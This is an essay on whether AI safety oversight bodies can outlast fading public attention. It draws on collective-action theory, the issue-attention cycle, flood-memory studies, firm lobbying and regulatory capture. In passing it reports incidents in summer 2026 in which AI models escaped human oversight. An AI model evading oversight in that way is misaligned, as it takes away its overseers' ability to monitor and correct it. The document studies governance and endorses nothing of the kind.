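# Public attention and the long-term survival of AI safety oversight

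## AI oversight and the people who watch it

AI safety oversight is the work that public institutions do to find and limit the dangers of AI systems. They test models, investigate accidents, license products, or write and enforce rules for AI developers. An oversight body is any public institution that does such work, for AI or for another technology or industry.

As of December 2026, AI oversight is a patchwork. Several governments run institutes that test the most advanced ("frontier") models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described them as technical bodies with no regulatory powers. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI,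 according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The European Union has binding rules, and those for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A year later the European Commission gained powers to evaluate such models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. In the United States the binding laws are state laws, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal proposals under consideration on 4 December, each of which would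 create a regulator able to block dangerous models. A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Nearly all of this oversight dates from the past three years, when many people were worried about AI. It is not yet clear whether it can last if that worry fades.

### Two things people can take for granted

The benefits of AI can draw attention away from its oversight. When a service works every day, people stop talking about it and about who inspects it; few people who drink tap water could name the water inspector. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, encountered a similar attitude in focus groups on data centres. When some participants heard that data centres help run GPS navigation and Netflix, they replied that those services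 already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more. They gave the industry no credit for services they took for granted, and they remained hostile to its buildings. So as the benefits become familiar, companies may lose goodwill and inspectors may lose public attention.

Effective oversight removes some of the evidence that it is needed, because nobody sees the accidents it prevents. Suppose a testing institute persuades a developer to hold back a model that would have helped someone make a pathogen. The only visible result is a late product. After ten years without an accident, a voter could conclude that the rules are working or that the danger was never large, and the record would fit either view. The delays, fees and paperwork remain visible throughout.

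AI has not yet had enough quiet years for people to take its safety for granted. In September 2026, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight. For now, people seem more likely to take AI's benefits for granted.

### Why a shared benefit has few defenders

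Fading public attention would matter less if the people who benefit from oversight were organised. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually don't organise, even when every member would benefit, and that ordinary self-interest is enough to explain why.

Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry that summarises his argument, describes farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports. If the tariff passes, each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it. His own dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes, so he gains nothing by paying them, and every other farmer can reason the same way. Elinor Ostrom quotes the conclusion of Olson's book that, unless the group is small or has some means of compulsion or reward, "rational, self-interested individuals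 will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Clean air is another example, and closer to AI safety. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that one person's restraint in polluting makes no noticeable difference to anyone, including that person.

The argument depends mainly on group size. Let a political victory be worth V in total to a group of n identical members, and let c be the cost of winning it. A member who acts alone receives V/n, and so has reason to act only if V/n is greater than c. That share falls from half in a group of two to a millionth in a group of a million. Small groups also have an advantage because each member notices what the others do. Two large firms, for example, can bargain over who pays for the lobbyist. In a very large group, which Olson calls "latent", nobody notices one person's absence, so the bargaining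 never starts.

Olson argues that some large groups manage to organise because they offer something only contributors can have. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and doctors' and lawyers' associations provide journals, referrals and insurance. Consumers and taxpayers have no equivalent, and most don't belong to any organisation that works for their common interest. Their thinly spread stake is called a diffuse interest, as opposed to a concentrated interest, where a few holders each have enough at stake to organise.

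Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule costs five AI firms $100 million a year each and is worth $5 a year to each of 300 million people. Its total benefit is $1.5 billion a year, three times its total cost of $500 million. If a lobbying campaign to kill the rule costs $10 million, one firm could pay for all of it and expect to come out ahead within a year, as long as the chance of success was better than one in ten. If the five firms split the bill, the chance would only have to be better than one in fifty. A citizen who spends a dollar's worth of time on a letter defending the rule would need a one-in-five chance that this particular letter saves it. Even counting twenty years of benefits, the citizen would need a one-in-a-hundred chance, and no single letter is that likely to save the rule.

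If everyone in this example contributed one per cent of a year's stake, citizens would spend $15 million and the firms $5 million, but only the firms have a reason to pay.

The figure of five firms is close to the real number. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six frontier developers are in the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence. The $5 figure is much less certain, because much of the value of AI oversight may lie in slightly lowering the chance of an enormous loss, and nobody can put a dollar value on that with confidence.

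*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the same reasoning to large technology companies and treats the imbalance as a cause of capture, in which a regulator consistently serves the interests of the industry it regulates instead of the public's. But the public's side has some organised defenders, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, which all signed the September letter to the Senate. Their existence is hard to square with a strong reading of Olson but fits a weaker one, since a small professional staff can lobby on behalf of millions who never join. An oversight body's constituency is an organised group that will notice and object when someone weakens that body. It is uncertain whether today's advocates of AI oversight would still be such a group after a decade without headlines.

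### Who pays and who gains

In the late 1970s, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sent students into government agencies to test theories of regulation he thought misguided, especially capture theory, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The resulting book (1980) sorts policies into a table by whether their costs, and separately their benefits, fall on a few or on many. The examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

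| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

The hypothetical rule is a case of entrepreneurial politics. Five firms have strong reasons to fight it and its beneficiaries have weak reasons to campaign for it, so a legislator, a journalist reporting a scandal, or someone else has to rouse them. Repealing the rule would be client politics, because it would give five firms a large gain and take $5 from everyone else. Client politics doesn't depend on rousing the public, so the same rule can be hard to pass and fairly easy to repeal once people have stopped watching.

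Paul Quirk wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) that political scientists have used the table widely and to good effect. AI's place in it is less clear. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to the many established groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including teachers, lawyers, the health care industry and media companies. These groups are already organised and could press a regulator as hard as the AI firms do, which would move some AI rules into interest-group politics. But they mostly want protection for their own trades. A lawyers' association that fights automated legal advice has no particular reason to defend a laboratory that tests whether models can help with weapons.

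Another objection, which *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) credits to Peter Schuck, is that often nobody knows how a policy's costs and benefits will fall. This objection is especially strong for frontier AI.

Wilson thought that what regulators do depends on more than the distribution of costs and benefits. A single theory of regulatory politics, he wrote, is "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". He also gave weight to ideas, to the professional standards of agency staff and to their fear of catastrophe. In DeLong's account, officials at the US drug regulator dreaded another thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects. Such fear could keep an agency strict long after the public had stopped paying attention. But at the board that regulated airlines, officials feared the bankruptcy of a major carrier, and that fear pulled the agency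 towards the industry.

### What people say and what they vote on

Even so, the public is not indifferent to AI when asked about it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Five weeks before the November midterm elections, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. These polls measure opinion rather than salience, which is how much an issue affects what people think about and how they vote.

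Pollsters usually measure an issue's salience by asking an open question that doesn't mention it. Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In September 2026, 1% gave an answer that Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists under "advancement of computers/technology", compared with 30% for government and poor leadership and 13% for the cost of living. In Buchanan's post-election polling, AI came last among the things that had driven voters' choices, also at 1%. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

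These low numbers probably understate the concern somewhat. Gallup (2026) reports a sample of 1,200 adults for its July round and a margin of error of four points, which is too large to distinguish 1% from 3%. A worker who expects to lose a job to AI may also answer "jobs" instead of "AI". And people do vote on AI-related questions that affect them directly. Mills reported that the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres in November 2026. This fits Olson's argument, since a nearby data centre, with its demands on water and electricity, gives residents a much more concentrated stake than a national testing regime does.

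Salience matters more than opinion for the survival of an oversight body. A legislator who wants to cut a testing institute's budget has little to fear from a 66% majority in favor of regulation if hardly any of them will base their vote on the issue. Decline is also harder to measure, because support for regulation could stay at two-thirds for thirty years while people stopped thinking about the subject. AI also has almost no room to fall on Gallup's question, so evidence of fading attention would have to come from other measures, such as news coverage or the number of legislative hearings.

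### Three claims to test

The fear that AI oversight will wither as people lose interest combines three claims, and each could be true without the others.

1. *Public attention fades.* After the alarm that created an oversight body, salience falls and stays low for years at a time. Dangers that held the public's attention for decades without fresh disasters would count against this. So would a technology that caused visible harm so often that attention never had time to lapse, and on the record of 2026 AI could turn out to be one.

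2. *Industry attention does not fade.* Firms go on following and contesting the rules long after everyone else has stopped. The claim would fail if they cut their lobbying once a rule was settled. A subtler difficulty is that firms may keep watching and come to defend the rule, because they have already paid to comply and repeal would help rivals who have not. Their attention would then be no threat.

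3. *The gap erodes oversight bodies.* Erosion means the loss of a body's real power, whether or not anyone repeals its founding law. It includes drift, where the rules stay the same while the technology changes underneath them. Oversight bodies that kept or gained power through long quiet periods would count against the claim, and so would bodies that lost power while the public was watching closely. CAISSI may prove to be an early example of the latter. Five days after the midterms, PBS News carried a report that the centre's staff had received a request to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. If that request weakens the centre, a distracted public will be an unlikely explanation.

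The third claim is the hardest to establish. Attention to most things declines, and most agencies have bad years, so the two will often coincide by chance. Comparing oversight bodies that lost similar amounts of public attention but then fared differently would provide better evidence.

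## How public attention to a danger fades

The standard account of fading attention comes from Anthony Downs, who argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public concern about most American domestic problems rises and falls in a regular sequence, which he called the issue-attention cycle. He thought this cycle explained the public's sense of crisis better than changes in the problems themselves did. His example was the sudden American interest in the environment around 1970.

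### Downs's five stages

1. *Pre-problem.* The harm exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it.

2. *Alarmed discovery.* Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, make the public aware of the problem. Along with the alarm comes "euphoric enthusiasm", a confidence that society can solve the problem fairly soon.

3. *Realising the cost.* People gradually see that a solution would take a great deal of money and would require large groups to give something up. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people benefit from driving.

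4. *Decline.* Intense interest drains away, usually while some newer issue is entering its own stage of alarm.

5. *Post-problem.* The issue gets little attention, apart from "spasmodic recurrences of interest". It still gets more than it did before its discovery, partly because institutions set up during the alarm are still at work.

Downs attributed the decline to three reactions, which most people feel in some mixture. Some get discouraged, others find the problem threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. In his account, attention fades while the problem is still largely unsolved, because a solution looks too expensive. Attention can also fade because a solution seems to have worked, as when the water drinker forgets the inspector because the water is always clean. An oversight body could face both problems.

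### Does AI fit the cycle?

Downs thought that only some problems follow this course, and that they generally share three features. They hurt a minority much more than they hurt most people. The arrangements that cause the suffering also bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. And the problems are not exciting, or no longer are.

AI benefits both powerful groups and ordinary users. A model that could help someone make a pathogen may also write good software and earn its developer a lot of money, so a rule that delays it hurts customers as well as the developer. Voters may not notice this loss until the rule is in force.

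The condition about uneven suffering is harder to apply to AI. Downs had in mind problems such as poverty and unemployment, which hurt millions of people but usually less than 15% of the population. Some harms from AI fit this pattern, including job losses in particular trades and the strain that data centres put on particular towns. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would threaten nearly everyone, but it has not happened. Public attention to it may still fade in much the same way. Downs argued that most people do not suffer directly enough from a problem to keep thinking about it, and that is even more true of a future harm.

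Of the conditions that make public attention fade, a lack of excitement is the one AI fits least well. Public interest in the riots dropped once they stopped appearing on television every night. AI developers keep releasing new systems, and some of the failures make vivid stories, as the escapes of summer 2026 did. A technology that keeps changing could stay in the news for decades. But most of that news may be about new products, and a public fascinated by AI could still ignore the people who inspect it.

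It is also unclear which stage AI has reached. Only about 1% of Americans name it as the country's most important problem, so by that measure mass alarm has not arrived. Yet governments have already set up testing institutes. Perhaps alarm among officials and experts was enough to create them, or perhaps public attention has yet to peak. If it has yet to peak, the years of low attention that would test whether these institutes last are further off than their founding dates suggest.

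### What outlasts the attention

Downs based the cycle on his own observation and offered no measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for it in 2,071 organisational changes in the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. Each change was coded as an initiation (a new organisation), a succession (one organisation replacing another that had a similar task or clientele) or a termination (abolition without a replacement). Such changes take a deliberate decision and often a law, so a cluster of them in one policy area suggests that politicians were paying attention to it.

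Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for organisational change. Defence had 61% of its changes in the 1940s, and environmental policy had 67% in the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood compared these peaks with the answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question in 79 polls. Twelve policy areas came up in the answers. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of them, and in the decade after in four. In the remaining area, welfare, the government reorganised before public concern peaked, and the same could happen with AI.

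In the five areas for which Peters and Hogwood compared activity before and after the peak decade, it averaged 66% higher afterwards. Much of the later activity replaced existing organisations. In commerce, for example, these replacements, or successions, rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Outright abolition, or termination, was the least common kind of change. Across the whole period the tables list 786 initiations and 973 successions, which leaves 312 terminations, or 15% of the total.

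This qualifies Downs more than it contradicts him, since he had written in passing that institutions created during the alarm "almost always persist". But his cycle is easy to read as one in which everything subsides together. Peters and Hogwood explain why organisations can outlast the alarm. Once an organisation exists, nobody has to argue again that the government should deal with the problem. Its staff want to keep their jobs and their say over how the work is done, and its clients would lose benefits they already receive if it closed.

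The 66% figure is weaker than it looks. One of the five areas, education, peaked in the 1970s according to the published table. That is the last decade in the data, so there is no later decade to compare. Defence activity probably stayed high after the 1940s because of the Cold War. Housing also peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five, and its later activity averaged about 16 changes a decade, the same as in the 1930s.

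Counting organisations does not measure their power, which is a more serious limit for the study of oversight. Peters and Hogwood point out that the Army Corps of Engineers greatly changed its approach to the environment with hardly any change in its structure. An agency could also lose half its inspectors, or keep applying forty-year-old rules to new machines, without affecting the count. Survival can also be shorter than it looks at the time. Downs's example of an institution that had outlived public interest was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran War on Poverty programmes, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981.

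Opinions, like institutions, can outlast public attention. In the years after 1970, pollution largely disappeared from the problems Americans named in answer to open questions. Yet a review in the magazine Resources of a decade of polling found that support for environmental protection had lasted. A later Resources article offers a fairly reassuring explanation, that a society that agrees on its ends tends to leave the means to its elected representatives. People want toxic waste sites cleaned up, but most know nothing about the arguments over renewing Superfund, the law that deals with them. On this view the public has delegated the problem rather than forgotten it, though the details of the law are still left to whoever is following them.

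Later research supports the rise and fall of attention better than it supports five orderly stages. Studies of political agendas in several countries have found that attention stays stable for long periods, rises in short bursts, and then returns to its usual level. Downs also expected attention to fall, but he thought it would settle at a higher level than before. Canadian data on attention to nuclear energy and acid rain between 1977 and 1992 gave the cycle little support, although critics found fault with the data and the statistical analysis.

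### How quickly attention falls

Downs said that the length of each stage varied from issue to issue, and he gave no figures. Network scientists have since proposed a formula for the way attention to a cultural product declines. In their model attention has two sources. People talk about a new film or scientific paper while it is fresh, and later they come across it in records such as archives and reference lists. Talk dies down quickly but leaves some records behind, and attention that comes from records fades much more slowly. Total attention after t years is

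S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p+r)t) + r·e^(−qt)]

N is the attention at the start, when all of it comes from conversation. Attention from conversation fades at the rate p and shifts to records at the rate r, so it shrinks at the combined rate p + r. Attention from records fades at the rate q. The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

Take an invented case in which N is 100 and the yearly rates are p = 0.4, r = 0.1 and q = 0.02. The formula becomes S(t) = 79.2e^(−0.5t) + 20.8e^(−0.02t), which gives these values:

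| Years since the start | From conversation | From records | Total attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 37 | 12 | 49 |
| 5 | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| 20 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Public attention to a danger falls by half in about two years and by half again in about three more. After that it declines very little, and the attention left at year ten takes more than thirty years to halve.

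The formula fitted the data better than two simpler curves. The data covered citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million patents, and present-day online attention to songs, films and the biographies of athletes. Conversation was the main source of attention to songs, films and papers for roughly five to ten years, and to athletes for 15 to 30 years. None of these is a policy issue. The formula has no term for a new disaster that gets people talking again, and few people stand to gain if the public forgets a song. The general shape may carry over to public dangers, but there is no reason to expect the same rates.

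Records of a danger would include accident reports, school lessons, memorials and statutes. The formula measures how often people consult such records, but not whether they behave differently as a result. Studies of floods come closer to measuring behavior, because after a flood people have to decide where to build and whether to buy insurance.

### What people do after a flood

In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) used the locations of new settlements as evidence of what people remembered. They studied 1,293 towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic, and seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. They measured each settlement's height above the nearest watercourse, then compared settlements founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded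 in the first and second 25-year generations after it.

In the first generation after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground, but the next generation built at about the usual pre-flood height again. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory depended on living witnesses and faded as they died. Chronicles preserved accounts of the floods, but these do not seem to have affected where ordinary people built. Systematic mapping of flood zones came only with planning authorities, mostly in the twentieth century.

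This evidence can be read in other ways. Settlements outside the Vltava basin, intended as a control group, showed an even larger rise after the floods. Fanta and colleagues reply that many of the floods hit much of Central Europe, which is plausible but leaves the study without a clean comparison. The difference in the number of settlements inside mapped flood zones between the periods before and after floods was not statistically significant on its own. Founders may also have remembered the danger and decided that daily access to water was worth a flood once in several generations. As the population grew, safe land ran short. The move back to the river could therefore have been a deliberate trade-off that more vivid memories would not have prevented.

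In the United States, standard home insurance does not cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and does not charge households more for having been flooded. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared the number of policies per person in American communities from 1990 to 2007 with the dates of floods large enough for a presidential disaster declaration.

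The number of flood insurance policies rose by 8% in the year of a flood and peaked the year after, at 9% above its pre-flood level. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the increase was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, a separate analysis, found a similar rise of 7% in the year after a disaster declaration, but the effect was gone after five years.

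Most communities already had decades of flood records and public flood maps, so homeowners could learn very little from one more flood. Gallagher simulated how people would have responded if they had given proper weight to fifty years of floods, and the simulation could not reproduce the sudden jump and decline. People acted as if recent floods mattered much more than earlier ones. When a second flood hit the same community, the same rise and decline followed.

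Gallagher considers two explanations. Residents may forget the flood, or those who remember it may move away and newcomers who never saw it may take their place. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities, which fits the second explanation, but counties with high in-migration did not differ significantly from the rest. The distinction matters for oversight because legislatures and agencies also have turnover. Elections and retirements could remove the committee members who remember an accident, even if no individual member forgot it.

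The Czech settlements suggest a time scale of about 25 years, and the American insurance records suggest five to nine. Part of the gap may come from measurement, since Fanta and colleagues grouped settlements by generation and could not have seen a decline that began after ten years. The decisions also differ. The founders of a village choose a site once, and the village stays there after they stop worrying, whereas an insurance policy lapses unless somebody renews it. An oversight body whose budget depends on a yearly vote is more like the insurance policy.

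Gallagher suggests multi-year or automatically renewing policies, which would keep insurance at the level people choose just after a flood. But he cautions that most homeowners pay 30% to 40% more for insurance than their expected damage, and that some may overreact to a flood and buy too much cover. A law that fixes the public's response when alarm is highest could likewise lock in a mistake.

### Events that restart attention

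Attention can also come back. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change political agendas. These are focusing events, sudden and visible harms that draw more attention to a problem from citizens and policymakers, who often then press for a solution. In Downs's terms, a focusing event can cause the initial alarm or revive an issue that has reached the post-problem stage.

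The COVID-19 pandemic profoundly affected the agendas of the US Congress and the national media, but it did not fit the classic definition of a focusing event, which requires the event to be sudden. Harms that build up over years, such as a gradual loss of jobs to AI, may also lack a single moment that forces a response.

A focusing event tends to direct attention to its own kind of danger. The United States remade much of its emergency management after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, then coped badly with Hurricane Katrina four years later. If the first major AI scandal involved faked videos, the reforms that followed might do little to support laboratories that test whether models can help with weapons.

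People also respond to disasters that happen elsewhere. In Gallagher's data, communities that had escaped a flood but shared a local television market with a flooded one increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded community did, and the effect lasted six years. Local stations in those markets ran three times as many flood stories when there was a disaster. The response was no stronger in places whose own flood history resembled that of the flooded community, so people seem to have reacted to the coverage without considering how far it applied to them. An AI accident in one country could similarly revive support for oversight in another, though probably less strongly than at home.

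Successful prevention makes focusing events rarer, so people are reminded less often why they wanted it. If accidents happen at random, once every T years on average, and the public stays alert for nine years after each one, then people are alert for a share 1 − e^(−9/T) of the time. With an accident every ten years on average, that share is 59%. If an oversight body reduces the rate to one every fifty years, it falls to 16%. The nine-year figure comes from flood insurance and could be wrong for AI, but for any fixed period, the share falls as accidents become rarer.

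The fading of public attention partly corrects itself. If politicians weaken an oversight body that nobody is watching, accidents become more common, attention returns, and a legislature may rebuild the body. Learning from accidents in this way is tolerable when they are frequent and limited in scale, but it would be terrible for a danger whose first large accident could kill millions of people.

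Supporters of an oversight body can try to maintain public attention without an accident, but they face a dilemma over what to publicise. Evidence that oversight works may persuade people that somebody is dealing with the problem and they can turn to other things. Stories of failure raise more alarm, but they also give the body's opponents a reason to say it is not worth its budget.

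## How regulated industries keep watching, and what they gain

A regulated firm deals with its regulator every year, whether or not there has been an accident. It files reports, pays fees and waits for approvals, and it has staff whose job is to deal with the regulator. These recurring deadlines keep the firm paying attention, whereas homeowners may drop their flood insurance a few years after the last flood.

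### Why firms that lobby go on lobbying

Since 1996, lobbyists in the United States have had to disclose their clients, their fees and the issues they work on, so researchers can track firms over time. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed 3,260 publicly traded American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% of them lobbied the federal government at any point in that period. But a firm that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next, and in a typical year 96% of lobbying spending came from firms that had also lobbied the year before.

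Firms that lobby tend to keep doing so, rather than hiring lobbyists when Congress takes up a bill that affects them and dropping them afterwards. Kerr and colleagues think entry costs explain this. A firm that starts lobbying has to find the right people, teach them its business, learn the legal rules and work out who its allies are. It also has to earn the trust of officials, which takes years. A firm that stops may have to do much of this again if it returns.

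Suppose, with invented figures, that opening a Washington office costs $500,000 and running it costs $200,000 a year. In a quiet year, the office's work is worth $100,000. A firm without an office has no reason to open one that year. A firm that already has one loses $100,000 by keeping it, but if it closes the office and needs it the following year, it must spend another $500,000 to reopen it. The firm should keep the office if the chance of needing it next year is greater than one in five.

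A large firm might lobby every year simply because it is large, so persistence alone does not prove that entry costs matter. After allowing for such differences between firms, Kerr and colleagues still found that lobbying in one year raised a firm's probability of lobbying the next year by 44 percentage points. They consider this estimate too low.

They also tested the idea on a change in immigration law. The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreign workers for a limited time. Congress had raised the yearly cap to 195,000 visas, but the increase expired in 2004 and the cap fell back to 65,000. Congress had set the expiry date years earlier, so the firms' lobbying in 2004 could not have determined the timing. Among 171 large firms with many patents, the share that lobbied on skilled immigration rose from 6% to 12% in a year. All the firms that lobbied on it in 2004 had lobbied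 on some issue in 2003, but only half had lobbied on skilled immigration that year. Almost all the firms that depended on the visas but had no lobbyists stayed out. In the full sample of 3,260 firms, only Nike took up the issue between 2004 and 2006 without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years.

So firms do not watch every rule closely all the time. Few of them lobbied on the visa cap while it was too high to affect anyone, but they kept a lobbying operation running and could turn it to a new issue within a year. The public has no such operation, and a new group defending an oversight body would face the same entry costs as a new firm. VoxEU's *The dynamics of firm lobbying*, a summary of the research, suggests that these costs "fix the players in the game" and may raise the risk of capture.

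If every firm had a 92% chance of continuing to lobby each year, only 43% would lobby for ten more years without a break. The biggest spenders were more consistent. They lobbied in every year of the study and accounted for 35% of all spending.

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) give better evidence on how long a particular lobbying fight lasts in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They picked 98 issues by asking a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for four years. Lobbying went on for at least six years on 62 of the issues and stopped within the first two years of the study on only 11.

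Some of the exceptions were safety rules. A law to protect hospital workers from needle injuries passed Congress unanimously, and nobody tried to repeal it. Congress also made no serious attempt to repeal a rule that cut the sulphur in petrol by 90%. Oil refiners disliked the rule, but carmakers and environmentalists supported it and the scientific evidence was strong. Industry attention can evidently fade, or at least stop being a threat, when a rule has powerful supporters within industry.

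### What firms seek after a law passes

The public tends to lose interest in a law once it passes, but lobbyists often keep working on it. In *Three Essays on Lobbying*, the political scientist Hye Young You (2014) examined 633,731 lobbying reports filed between 1998 and 2012 and matched them to 174 bills that began in the House of Representatives and became law. Of the lobbying on these bills, 44% took place after Congress's final vote, some of it more than 20 months later.

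The reports give only the period in which lobbying took place, so when a vote fell within that period, the order is unknown. The 44% figure excludes those cases, and it falls to 37% if they are all counted as lobbying before the vote. More than half of the matches concern laws from 2009 and 2010, when Congress rewrote the rules for both health care and banking. For laws from 2001 and 2002, the equivalent of the 44% figure was only 17%, so "almost half" may be too high for periods when Congress is less ambitious.

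Firms lobby at this stage because Congress leaves much undecided. The Occupational Safety and Health Act promised American workers safe and healthy conditions "so far as possible", and left a new agency to decide what those terms meant. A firm can ask for a favourable definition, a later deadline, an exemption or a share of a subsidy.

You's explanation adds to Mancur Olson's argument about why groups fail to organise. Before the vote, firms that would all gain from a bill also have a free-rider problem. After the vote, much of what is left to win goes to individual firms, and a firm that doesn't ask may get nothing. In her model, the chance to lobby after the vote makes firms lobby less before it. Figures for two laws fit this account. Of 205 lobbying reports that named a 2006 tax law, 171 described lobbying after it passed. An act on nuclear cooperation with India left little for individual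 firms to claim, and none of its 25 reports came after the vote. Firms can also oppose each other at this stage. Two derivatives exchanges that had both opposed the Dodd-Frank banking law later took opposite sides on a rule under it.

Much of the later lobbying takes place in less visible offices. Haeder and Yackee's *Psst, wanna change the law?* describes how hundreds of groups lobbied the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that most Americans have never heard of, over the rules for carrying out the Affordable Care Act. Agencies must also invite and consider written comments on most draft rules.

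It is harder to tell how much firms gain from this. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on comments. Early studies found little sign of a business advantage, while later ones with more data found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. But one researcher who examined 854 rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Tran and colleagues also analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. Comparing comments of the same length, they found that businesses cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that AI firms capture regulators through comments alone, though comment data would not show influence through private meetings or job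 offers.

Firms can also complain to legislators. Hall and Miler (2008) describe how interest groups sound a "fire alarm" in Congress when an agency's decision harms them, so that members can step in. This saves legislators from monitoring every agency themselves. But only people who are watching an agency can sound the alarm, so if firms are watching and the public is not, legislators will hear far more about rules that are too strict than about rules that are too weak.

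### How an oversight body weakens without a public fight

Repealing a safety law requires a vote, which attracts reporters. A government or industry that wants less oversight has several quieter options, and sometimes an oversight body weakens without anyone intending it.

- *Budget cuts.* The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees toys and household goods, had nearly 1,000 staff in 1980 and about 400 in 2007. Its founding law stayed in force throughout.

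- *Appointments.* A government can choose leaders who want the body to do less, or leave posts empty. For part of 2007 the same commission had too few members for a quorum, so it could not issue binding rules.

- *Narrow rule-writing.* Suppose a law requires AI developers to report "serious incidents" and lets an agency define the term. If the agency counts only incidents in which someone dies, it will never hear about most of the warnings.

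- *Non-enforcement.* Inspectors can visit less often or settle for smaller fines. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a study of the US mine safety agency by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer. Enforcement there depended partly on who led the agency and on how salient mine safety was at the time.

- *Delegation of checks to the firms.* An agency that lacks staff or expertise may let a company's own employees do some of the checking, as the US air safety regulator did with Boeing.

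- *Drift.* The main US provisions on the safety of cosmetics hardly changed from 1938 until 2022, and in all that time the Food and Drug Administration had no power to order a harmful cosmetic off the market. A rule that covers only AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would drift in a similar way if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less.

- *Preemption.* In July 2016 Vermont began to require labels on genetically modified food. Congress overrode the state's law before the month was over, and the federal labelling rule that replaced it did not become compulsory until 2022.

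None of these steps proves bad intent. A legislature may cut every agency's budget in a recession, and a regulator may delegate a check because the firm's engineers understand the product best. The public is hard to rouse against such steps because each one looks like ordinary administration, and the loss of oversight may become obvious only after several of them.

### Why agencies might come to serve industry

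Several scholars have tried to explain why regulators end up close to the firms they regulate. They disagree about when it happens and whether it can be reversed.

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. During gestation, reformers campaign for a law. In its youth the commission is zealous, but its staff are inexperienced and face well-organised firms. By maturity it has lost the public's interest and politicians' support. It settles into routine and begins to treat the industry's health as its own responsibility. In old age it mostly protects existing arrangements, until a scandal or an emergency prompts reform. Bernstein's account resembles the cycle of public attention that Anthony Downs described 17 years later, as seen from inside the agency.

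In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because the state can keep out new competitors or hold up prices. He took from Olson the point that a few producers can organise more easily than many consumers (ProMarket, 2021). He concluded that industries generally obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. His article became the best-known statement of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never used the phrase "regulatory capture". If Stigler was right, regulators generally serve industry from the start, and fading public attention makes little difference because the public never had control.

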